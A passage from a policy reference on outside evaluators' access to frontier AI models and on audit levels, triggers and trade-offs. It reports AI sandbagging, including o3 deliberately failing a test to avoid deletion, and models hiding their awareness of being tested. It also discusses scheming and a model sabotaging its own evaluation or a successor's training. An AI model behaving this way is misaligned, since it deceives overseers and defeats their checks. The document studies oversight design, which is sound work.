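| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with chains of thought and logits; classifiers on or off; company statements and a few internal records | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses); document review; interviews with key staff | All frontier developers, as a minimum |
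| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; removal of any safeguard; samples of logs and training data; computing, incident and decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging; checks that the audited model is the deployed one | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; full computing records; any relevant employee, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; research on the models' inner workings; review of major decisions as they happen | None yet, though the leading companies should run pilots |
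| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company; weights and training data; several audit teams with full access; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks, including destructive tests of samples; unannounced visits; rewards for whistleblowers | None yet, with pilots to follow those for AAL-3 |

A frontier developer here means one whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. One suggested definition of the most advanced group is companies that, within the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

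The levels differ in what the auditor can conclude. After a three-week audit at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor would have taken most of the company's statements on trust, and could have missed an ability that needs skilled prompting. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. These checks would expose carelessness or selective reporting of results, but not a training run that the company had hidden.

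At AAL-3, an auditor who has watched the company's use of computing power for years could rule out hidden training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when the proposal came out. The proposal projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of 2026, and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if heavy investment began soon. Part of the difficulty is proving that nothing has been left out of the audit. An employee can carry weights out of a data centre on a memory stick, and an auditor who has examined every disclosed model would not know.

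Brundage and colleagues would make access proportional to both the risk people believe a company's systems pose before the audit and the confidence the audit is meant to provide. They also mention a company's strong incentive to cut corners as a reason for deeper access. Two developers with equally capable models could then need different audits if one was rushing to release ahead of a rival.

### Why the two scales don't match

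The Access Levels (AL) describe what goes into a test, and the AI Assurance Levels (AAL) describe the conclusions an audit can support. The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. For example, an evaluator gets logits at AAL-1 but only text at AL1. AL3 calls for a little over 20 business days, while AAL-3 takes years.

A company could give an evaluator everything in AL3 for its main product and still be far from AAL-3. Suppose the evaluator studies that model's activations and gradients for six weeks and finds nothing wrong, while the company's engineers are using a newer model that the evaluator has never heard of. The evaluation may be excellent evidence about the product, but it can't support a favourable opinion of the company. An auditor could, however, reach AAL-2 with only grey-box access to the models, because much of the added confidence comes from repeating the company's tests,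 reading its decision records and talking to its staff.

Lawmakers would therefore need to decide what they wanted to learn before choosing a scale. The Access Levels fit better for finding out whether a new model can help someone make a pathogen, and the AI Assurance Levels fit better for finding out whether the public can rely on a company's account of its own safety.

### When deeper access is worth it

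The potential harm from deep access also rises with a model's danger, though the argument so far has treated it as roughly the same for every model. Thieves may gain little from a mediocre model, but they could do enormous harm with one that can design a pathogen. Greater danger therefore strengthens the case against deep access as well as the case for it.

A simple inequality helps to show the effect. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. Deeper access pays when

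p × d × L > q × C + k

where p is the chance that the model has a hidden danger, d the added chance of detecting it with deeper access, L the harm that detection would avert, q the added chance of a leak, C the harm from a leak, and k the fixed cost of the work.

Let p = 0.02, d = 0.3, L = 1,000, C = 500 and k = 2. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 6. If q is 0.001, the expected cost is 0.001 × 500 + 2 = 2.5, so deeper access is worthwhile. For a model with L and C both ten times larger and the same fixed cost, the expected benefit rises to 60.

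| Added chance of a leak (q) | Cost at the original stakes (benefit 6) | Does it pay? | Cost at ten times the stakes (benefit 60) | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 7 | No | 52 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 12 | No | 102 | No |

The middle row illustrates the proportionality argument, since deeper access is worthwhile for the dangerous model but not for the ordinary one. In the bottom row, higher stakes make deeper access a worse choice, because the expected loss grows from 6 to 42.

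The algebra explains why. If L and C both grow by a factor s, the condition becomes

s × (p × d × L − q × C) > k

When the part in brackets is negative, no increase in the stakes can make deeper access worthwhile. With these numbers, it is positive only if q is below 0.012. Higher stakes then help because the benefit grows while the fixed cost stays the same. At q = 0.01, for instance, deeper access becomes worthwhile once the stakes have more than doubled. If k were zero, the size of the stakes would not affect the decision. The case for raising depth with the stakes depends on the fixed cost, which includes the other work that scarce evaluators must give up. It also depends on keeping leaks unlikely, so a law that required deeper access for more dangerous models would have to require tighter security for that access. The actual value of q has to be estimated from evidence on leaks.

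Wider use can also raise the potential harm from an undetected fault without raising the potential harm from theft. If a large hospital group adopts a model that is already on the market, a fault could hurt many more people, but the model is no more useful to a thief. If L rises tenfold and C stays at 500, deeper access is worthwhile even at q = 0.02, with a benefit of 60 against a cost of 12. In this respect, wider use is a stronger reason for deeper access than greater capability is, although the Access Levels rely mainly on capability. A large jump in capability may still bring abilities that nobody has tested for and so raise p, which partly offsets this difference.

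The inequality assumes that a company would act on what the evaluator found. It also omits the benefit of correcting false alarms, which Charnock and colleagues count among the errors that more access and time can reduce. A developer that could show its model was safer than it appeared in a quick test would have its own reason to give evaluators access.

### How much detection deeper access buys

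The quantity d may be the hardest of these to estimate, and it varies with what the overseer is looking for. Goyal and colleagues measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it had and how much of a model's internals it could read.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Reading internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which query access reveals. In another task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. Performance improved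 as the auditor saw more of the internals.

The remaining task was to detect lies told by four language models with public weights. The score for this task is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect auditor would score 1.

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
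| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The auditors' average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. For some of these lies, seeing more of the internals lowered the score.

These results count against a rule that more dangerous models always need another tier of access. If an overseer already has one internal layer and wants to detect a familiar kind of lie, d for the next layer is close to zero. In the invented example, if d fell from 0.3 to 0.03, the benefit of deeper access would be 6 and the cost 7, even at ten times the stakes and the lowest chance of a leak. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose, and that an auditor who can't get one might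 negotiate for more of another.

This evidence is limited because two of the three tasks used very small models. The experiments also went no further than activations, so they didn't test what an overseer would gain from fine-tuning or from the training data. They do show that d depends on the question being asked about a model, so a regulator who knew only that a model was dangerous would not yet know which kind of access would help.

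### What should trigger each level

Charnock and colleagues suggest which releases might suit each Access Level, but they leave open when evaluators should be entitled to each one, naming the level of risk and the method of evaluation as possible conditions for later work to consider. Their wording also leaves room for dispute, because they match AL2 to "significant capability jumps" and AL3 to "step-changes" without a measure that separates the two. In one place they even describe AL3 as suitable for significant jumps when a release depends on the results. A developer would have every reason to call its new model a jump rather than a step-change. They also give the availability of secure tools as a reason for AL3, but such tools lower q in the inequality by reducing the downsides of access, and have no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

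Brundage and colleagues also leave open who should face which level of audit, beyond a minimum for all frontier developers and a goal for the leading ones. They do propose ways to set the requirements. Governments could require audits at a stated level before buying AI for health or defence, or tie different levels to different legal thresholds. Regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt companies that a threshold covered by mistake.

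Any threshold will sometimes misclassify a company. A threshold based on the computing power used in a model's initial training is easy to apply, but developers now get more of their gains from later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legislators to be able to change the thresholds as the technology changes. They also note that people disagree about whether it is worse to burden a harmless company or to regulate a dangerous one too lightly.

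The Access Levels also raise a problem of timing, because they are tied to releases. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with the wrong aims could do harm during training or internal tests. A proportionate law could set the level of access when training starts and revise it as results come in. But the regulator would then have to judge the risk of a model that nobody had yet been able to test. The case for deep access to every frontier model rests on the premise that such judgements can't be made reliably in advance.

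## The case for deep access to every frontier model

A rule that gives overseers deeper access to riskier models requires an estimate of each model's risk before anyone has inspected it deeply. For a new model, that estimate comes largely from tests. O'Brien points out in *Evaluation Awareness* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds, and rely on evaluations to judge whether a model has crossed them. If a shallow evaluation misses a danger, the model gets a low risk rating, and the rule then limits the overseer to the same kind of test that missed the danger.

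The main argument for deep access to every frontier model is that basing access on risk is circular, because overseers may need deep access to discover the risk. A hospital that scanned only patients who complained of pain would keep missing painless tumours, even with a better scanner.

The argument is weak for dangers that show up in a model's answers. If a helpful-only version gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen, an overseer can discover this by asking it, then raise the risk rating without inspecting the model's activations. The argument is much stronger for dangers that a model might conceal, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better during those tests.

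### What a low-risk rating is worth

Suppose developers release 100 models, of which five are dangerous. Shallow tests flag three of the dangerous models and 19 of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Rated low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

If overseers deeply inspect only the flagged models, they carry out 22 inspections and never look inside the two dangerous models that passed. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, and f the share of harmless models that they flag by mistake. The chance that a model with a low-risk rating is dangerous is then

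p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

which here is 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6%. The chance was 5% before any testing, so the low rating has only halved it. The expected benefit of deeper access, which was p × d × L in the earlier inequality, also halves if d and L stay the same. Deeper access would still be worthwhile for any model where the benefit was more than about twice the cost to begin with. But if the shallow tests flagged 95% of dangerous models instead of 60%, the chance would fall to 0.3%, and the circularity would matter far less.

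If deep inspection caught half of the dangers that shallow tests missed, overseers would have to inspect all 78 of the other models to find one more dangerous model. Whether that is worth the work depends on how much harm the model could do and how often shallow tests miss such models. Overseers who follow the risk-based rule never find out how often that happens, because they learn nothing more about the models that passed.

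### The minimum that Apollo Research and AVERI want

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, proposes that outside evaluators should get, at minimum, the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and the model's activations. The chain of thought can show whether a model suspects it is being tested and whether a deceptive act was deliberate. Versions with reduced safeguards may reveal tendencies that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Activations may show that a model is pursuing a deceptive goal, or has recognised a test, even when everything it writes looks harmless.

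The list draws on all three Access Levels, with reduced-safeguard versions from AL1, fine-tuning from AL2 and full activations from AL3. It doesn't include gradients, full training data or a copy of the weights. An evaluator with everything on the list would know much more than a customer, but less than many of the company's engineers.

The proposal is about loss of control, in which nobody can direct an AI system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Apollo Research and AVERI would give evaluators access to activations by default wherever anyone can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. They also tell evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present, so in effect they would give access to activations for every frontier model. The assumption rests on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and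 Meta that speculated about being tested, and on Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model recognised tests more often than it said so. This evidence makes it reasonable to plan for evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that every model has enough of it to distort a test.

Much of the published case for these inspections comes from staff at Apollo Research, which would also carry out many of them, so lawmakers would have good reason to want evidence from people who don't sell evaluations. O'Brien, who works on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion about access. He wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work with developers to identify the most useful kinds of access and turn them into standards. He also wants Congress to consider requiring secure access and funding independent evaluators. Outside assessment of AI has no equivalent to the recognised international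 guidelines for nuclear safety, so a common minimum would at least give evaluators and developers somewhere to start.

### The same access as the company's own evaluators

Apollo Research and AVERI also ask that outside evaluators get every form of access a company's own evaluators used. The company could refuse only by showing that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative it provides would let them run equally good tests. For example, if the company uses steering vectors to make a model less likely to treat a situation as a test, outsiders should be able to do the same.

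Parity avoids the circularity because nobody has to rate the model's risk before deciding how much access to give. Companies would also find it harder to dismiss a method as useless after relying on it. But parity rewards companies that do little to inspect their own models. A developer that studied its model's activations would have to let outsiders study them, while one that only ran prompts would only have to let outsiders do the same. Parity therefore needs to be combined with a fixed minimum level of access.

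The EU's Code of Practice comes close to parity by setting the same terms for internal and external evaluators, but a company could still argue that outsiders need less for their access to be "adequate". OpenAI has given a practical reason for treating the two differently. For one set of large worst-case experiments, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and evidence instead of running the tests themselves, because few organisations besides the major AI laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The assessors found gaps that mattered to the decision, and OpenAI addressed them. Such a review can show that an experiment doesn't support the company's conclusion, but it is less likely to uncover a danger the company didn't test for.

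In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on all frontier companies to take in independent evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November, appear much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) offer "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Evaluators therefore have to justify each request, rather than the company having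 to justify each refusal, as it would if they had the same access as employees.

### Triggers that need no deep inspection

The circularity argument applies to rules that measure risk with shallow tests. A law could instead base the depth of access on a fact that overseers can establish without looking inside the model.

| Trigger | When overseers can know it | How it fails | Who can manipulate it |
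|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training starts | Misses capable models that took little computing power and includes weak ones that took a lot | The developer, through how it counts or divides the training |
| Benchmark scores | Once there is a checkpoint to test | Scores understate what the model can do | The developer, by choosing the tests and prompts; the model, by sandbagging |
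| Developer's capability thresholds | When the developer finishes its evaluations | The evaluations miss the capability, or the threshold is vague | The developer, which writes and applies the threshold |
| Intended use | When the developer or buyer states it | Customers find new and riskier uses | The developer or customer, by describing the use narrowly |
| Internal deployment | When staff start using the model | The line between testing and use is unclear | The developer, by calling the use a test |
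| Incidents | After harm or a near miss | It comes late, and the definition may be narrow | Whoever decides what to report |

Training compute comes closest to avoiding the circularity, since a company has to plan for it before the model exists. But it can be a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek reported that R1's base model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. A threshold low enough to include R1 would also have included many weaker models. Supporters of deep access to every frontier model face the same problem, because they also need to decide which models count as frontier.

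Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but a model can deliberately underperform on them. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. O'Brien reports that the model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. Anyone who relied on the score alone would have underestimated the model. Because the researchers had planted the reason to fail, the result shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is.

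The Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe" models has the same weakness, since it relies partly on light benchmarks. A mistake about one model can therefore carry over to the next. Correcting it can take months, because if the older reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped.

A developer's own thresholds depend on the quality of its evaluations, which models now help to build. O'Brien notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the systems used to evaluate them. There is no suggestion that either model interfered, but a misaligned model with that job would have a chance to sabotage its own test.

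It is hard to hold a general-purpose model to its stated use. In 2026, organisations were already giving AI agents broad access to their networks to defend critical infrastructure, which an overseer checking a general assistant might not have considered. Intended use works better as a trigger for deeper access when a buyer knows what the model will do. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that governments set standard evaluations for frontier AI that they buy for high-stakes work, and a government could refuse to buy a model whose developer wouldn't allow those evaluations.

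Making internal deployment the trigger for inspection would cover models that never reach customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that inspecting such models is feasible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, over about a month. But this was a pilot, and under a legal trigger, a company that wanted to delay inspection could describe months of everyday use by its engineers as testing.

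Incidents show what a model does outside planned tests, so they can expose dangers that evaluators missed. But reporting rules have to define incidents broadly enough. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers narrowly defined incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A broader trigger could include near misses, which the Code of Practice defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

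### Why public release is too late

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of harm a misaligned model could do before release. The model might run copies of itself inside the company without permission, or tamper with its successor's training. An inspection at release would come after either event. If the successor was the model up for release, evaluators might also inspect the tampered model without access to the one that tampered with it.

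Internal versions of a model can have more power than public ones. Apollo Research warns that staff may let these versions change code, run commands and use company resources, and may discover what they can do through everyday use before anyone has fully assessed them.

Inspecting a model only at release may also miss signs of danger that were visible earlier. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model can escape detection in its final form only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might not meet both conditions. For instance, it might reason openly about how to game its training, before further training removes the visible signs. Apollo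 Research thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

Two of the four safety claims in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) are that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers and that the model never tried to do so during internal use. A developer should be able to make both claims, but testing a finished model can't establish either.

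Earlier access might also answer part of the objection about the burden on developers. Evaluators who work alongside a training run don't delay the launch to study a finished model, though they still need time and help from developers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would make outside scrutiny independent of the release schedule.

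### Starting shallow and escalating

The simplest reply to the circularity argument is that evaluators could inspect every model shallowly at first and go deeper when they see warning signs. This would save scarce evaluators for the models that seem to need them, but it works only if a shallow inspection reveals warning signs when something is wrong.

A hypothetical rule might grant access in three stages. Evaluators first query the model and read its chain of thought. If the model mentions in at least 5% of interactions that it is being tested, evaluators get access to its activations. If changing those activations makes the model behave worse, they may also fine-tune it and examine its training records.

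Claude Opus 4.6 would have stopped at the first stage. O'Brien gives the results of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

| | Previous model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified evaluations | 72% | 80% |
| Disclosed that it thought it was in an evaluation | 11% | 2.3% |
| Result under the invented rule | Evaluators get activations | Inspection stops |

The newer model was better at recognising tests, but it gets the shallower inspection under the rule because it mentioned tests less often. A regulator could lower the trigger to 2%, but the next model might mention tests in only 1% of interactions.

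The regulator could instead base the rule on how well a model recognises tests, and escalate at 60%. Opus 4.6 would then move to the second stage. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to recognising tests in that model, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased, so it would also move to the third stage. But the previous model would have passed 60% too, and so might most other frontier models, since they can generally tell tests from real use. The amended rule would therefore come close to requiring deep access to every frontier model.

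Escalating access still suits dangers that aren't concealed. If a helpful-only model suddenly gets better at hacking, evaluators can see that warning sign in its outputs, as long as the model is trying. The first stage would need some internal access to catch concealed dangers reliably.

### Inspecting a random sample

Overseers could also deeply inspect a random sample of the models that shallow tests rated low-risk. In the earlier example, 78 models had that rating and two of them were dangerous. A random sample of eight would include at least one of the two about 20% of the time. If deep inspection caught half of the dangerous models it examined, overseers would identify at least one about 10% of the time.

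Sampling is therefore a weak defence when a single missed model could be disastrous. It would, however, show how often a low-risk rating is wrong, which the risk-based rule never does. It would also give developers a reason to test carefully, since any release might be drawn. The savings would go mostly to evaluators, because every developer would still have to build a secure way to inspect its models in case one was chosen.

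### Making depth the default

Another approach is to require deep access unless the developer can justify less. The think tank interface proposed a similar default for whether outside assessment happens at all. It wanted the Code of Practice to require third-party assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The Code exempts developers whose search fails, but it also exempts "similarly safe" models. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision that the state's Senate passed in July 2026. It would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such provision, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a final bill.

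A developer could make a good case for less access by showing that evaluators had recently inspected almost the same model in depth. It might also offer access to one internal layer instead of all of them, because in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiment the first layer brought most of the gain. But if the developer's evidence was another set of shallow tests, the argument would again be circular. An exemption would be safer if it rested on an earlier deep inspection and an accurate record of what had changed since.

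This default would strain the supply of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn about hurried, low-quality audits, and that risk is greatest under a rule that covers every developer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by giving evaluators the right to inspect every frontier model without requiring a full inspection of each one. Evaluators might run a quick standard check on every model's activations and spend months on only a few. Apollo Research expects access to deepen gradually, because evaluators can't develop good methods without access and developers are reluctant to give access before the methods exist. It suggests starting with tests that developers run on their own checkpoints, or with training data from older runs, which would be less valuable to competitors.

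### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be how often deep inspection overturns a low-risk verdict. If evaluators inspect n such models, chosen at random, and overturn no verdicts, the highest overturn rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 20 inspections, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 inspections, far more than the few frontier developers could supply in a year. The count would also leave out dangers that deep inspection missed. But a single overturned verdict could be persuasive much sooner if it revealed a serious danger.

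Experiments with planted faults could provide evidence faster. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and see which teams find it. Goyal and colleagues cite one such exercise, in which a team with the weights and training data found the objective and a team limited to an API did not. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident, so these results can't establish the overturn rate for real models.

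The assessments at OpenAI may come closer. METR plans to search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the training reward. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six people, who will publish the limits of their access along with their findings.

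To measure what deeper access adds, these evaluators would need to record a verdict based on queries alone before looking at anything else, then publish whether deeper inspection changed it. If deep inspection kept finding serious problems in models that had passed shallow tests, the case for universal access would be very strong. If it almost never found any, and the same methods reliably found planted faults, evaluators could safely spend more of their time on models that show warning signs.

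## The case for keeping deep access rare

Companies that oppose a general right to deep access mostly accept outside testing. They think that the developer knows best which questions an outsider could usefully answer, and that the outsider should see only what those questions require. Each extra person who can see a model's internals takes up staff time, may learn valuable secrets and adds some risk of a leak. On this view, anyone who wants deeper access should have to show what it would achieve.

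In its report on how member firms use outside assessors, the Frontier Model Forum describes three roles for them. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and reasoning. Robustness means testing the model with the assessor's own methods. Supplementation means providing skills the developer lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist helps design an internal test.

| Assessment | What the assessor does | Access the Forum suggests | Weakness the Forum concedes |
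|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | A near-identical model, with the original prompts and scoring rules | Costly, and may expose trade secrets |
| Methodology review | Judges whether the tests measure the right thing | Documents on test design | Misses mistakes in running the tests |
| Holistic review | Checks the reasoning from results to the release decision | Risk analyses, test evidence and decision criteria | Documents may not match practice |
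| Open-ended assessment | Applies its own methods | A representative model, perhaps one with limited safety training | Skilled assessors are scarce |
| Adversarial testing | Tries to defeat the safeguards | A model with its safeguards, and a list of known weaknesses | Even experts miss some attacks |

An assessor could do all of this without access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", with weights and training data protected. It accepts that scrutiny should increase as a model approaches a dangerous threshold, but it leaves the timing and depth of that scrutiny to the developer.

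The Forum weakens its own case by reporting that safety training often changes a model's behaviour only superficially, leaving harmful abilities that are still accessible but that a tester limited to prompts could miss.

### Three ways to keep it rare

#### Voluntary agreements only

The lightest approach leaves access to negotiation between developers and evaluators. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued in September 2026 that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Later that month the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). If companies had to pay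 for the harm they caused, they would have a reason to commission whatever inspections seemed worthwhile, and no official would have to decide how deep those inspections should go.

But liability applies after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. The company under examination can narrow or withdraw voluntary access, as OpenAI's terms for its embedded evaluators suggest, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company.

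Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Amodei now also accepts the need for compulsion, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). But voluntary agreements can take effect sooner than a statute. Embedded evaluators had already begun work at Anthropic, without any law requiring it, when Amodei (2026) made that argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

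#### Vetted government institutes

A government could reserve deep access for its own institutes. These institutes don't sell evaluations to rival developers, and their staff can hold security clearances. They may also know more than companies do about classified areas, where the Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment may be particularly helpful because a developer may lack the data or expertise to test its own model. Developers have already shown government institutes details of their safety classifiers.

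The public would then have to trust the state as well as the company, because an institute might keep its findings secret. Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI, promote their national industries, and sometimes decide who may use a model. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Reserving access for government also doesn't guarantee that government will get it, since the American institute tests models under voluntary agreements.

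#### Deep access as a last resort

A law could also allow deep access only after shallower tests have failed to answer a specific question. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 1% of the time. They run 30 attempts and see no successes, which is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. They need about 300 attempts rather than deeper access. If they then suspect that the model failed on purpose, repeating the test won't tell them whether it did, and they have a specific reason to ask to fine-tune the model or inspect its activations.

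This rule resembles the EU's condition for seeing the source code of high-risk systems. It would prevent a good deal of needless inspection. It also relies less on shallow tests than a rule that waits for warning signs, because an inconclusive result is enough to justify deeper inspection. But a model that conceals a danger well could produce a result that looks conclusive. The rule's effect also depends on who decides whether a question is still open. If the developer decides, deeper access is effectively voluntary. A regulator could decide instead, after hearing from both the evaluator and the developer.

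### Trade secrets and divided loyalties

A rival that learned how a company filters its data or rewards its models during training could copy the method without stealing any files. There are so few evaluators that the same people often work for several competing developers, and even a scrupulous evaluator will remember one developer's techniques while working for another. Evaluators paid by the companies they judge have a second conflict of interest, since a harsh report may lose them business.

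Other industries manage similar confidentiality problems. Bank examiners read confidential loan files, and drug inspectors see manufacturing processes that competitors never learn about. Accounting firms audit companies that compete with each other. The law firm Cooley (2026) points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already provides for third-party audits of online platforms. Illinois's new law also bars the state's reports from including information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

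The comparison works well for company records but less well for weights. A leaked loan file embarrasses a bank and its customer, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model. Hurel and colleagues would limit what each evaluator can see and for how long, but they also recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. Conflicts of interest over fees need a separate remedy, such as having a regulator choose the evaluator or pay for the work.

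### Staff time and delayed releases

Outside assessment takes time even when the assessor doesn't see the model's internals. The Frontier Model Forum says full replication takes substantial time and computing power, and that holistic reviews work best when reviewers and developers can go back and forth over unclear points.

Sacks expects a regulator to create long queues of models waiting for approval, and compares it to a DMV, the state office that licenses American drivers. He also argues that China won't accept the same constraints. Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. Those rules don't show that China would delay a release for inspection, so Kahn answers only part of the objection.

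Some investors worry more about unpredictability. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build with "a moving target". A fixed legal timetable could suit such investors better than separate negotiations before every release.

Starting earlier would reduce the delay, and the Forum's advice partly supports this. The Forum finds methodology reviews most valuable while developers can still change their tests, but it prefers to run open-ended assessments on models close to release or already released, because earlier versions may have quirks that don't last. Evaluators could therefore build their tests early and wait to run them until the model is close to release. If a 20-day assessment took 12 days of preparation and eight of testing, early preparation would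 cut the delay to eight days, provided the tests still worked on the final version.

Companies have recently accepted longer delays voluntarily. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. But a company can plan around a delay when it chooses the timing, whereas a compulsory delay might come just as a competitor launches.

### Too few evaluators and no settled method

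In the dispute over Illinois's SB 315, some trade groups extended the argument from immaturity to the bill's yearly compliance audit. They thought the audit was premature, even though it may involve far less than white-box access to a model.

In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified against the bill for NetChoice, a trade association for internet businesses. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards existed for frontier safety. It also barred companies from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, without defining the term. Bos asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01%. An auditor could not check compliance with an undefined limit, and a company that misjudged the limit could face a penalty of up to $3 million.

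CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from another technology trade association, makes much the same case. The two documents share most of a sentence about the lack of a "credible or standardized ecosystem" for audits, so they are better read as one argument than two independent assessments. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) objected to the process, warning legislators against passing broad AI rules at the end of a session without enough deliberation.

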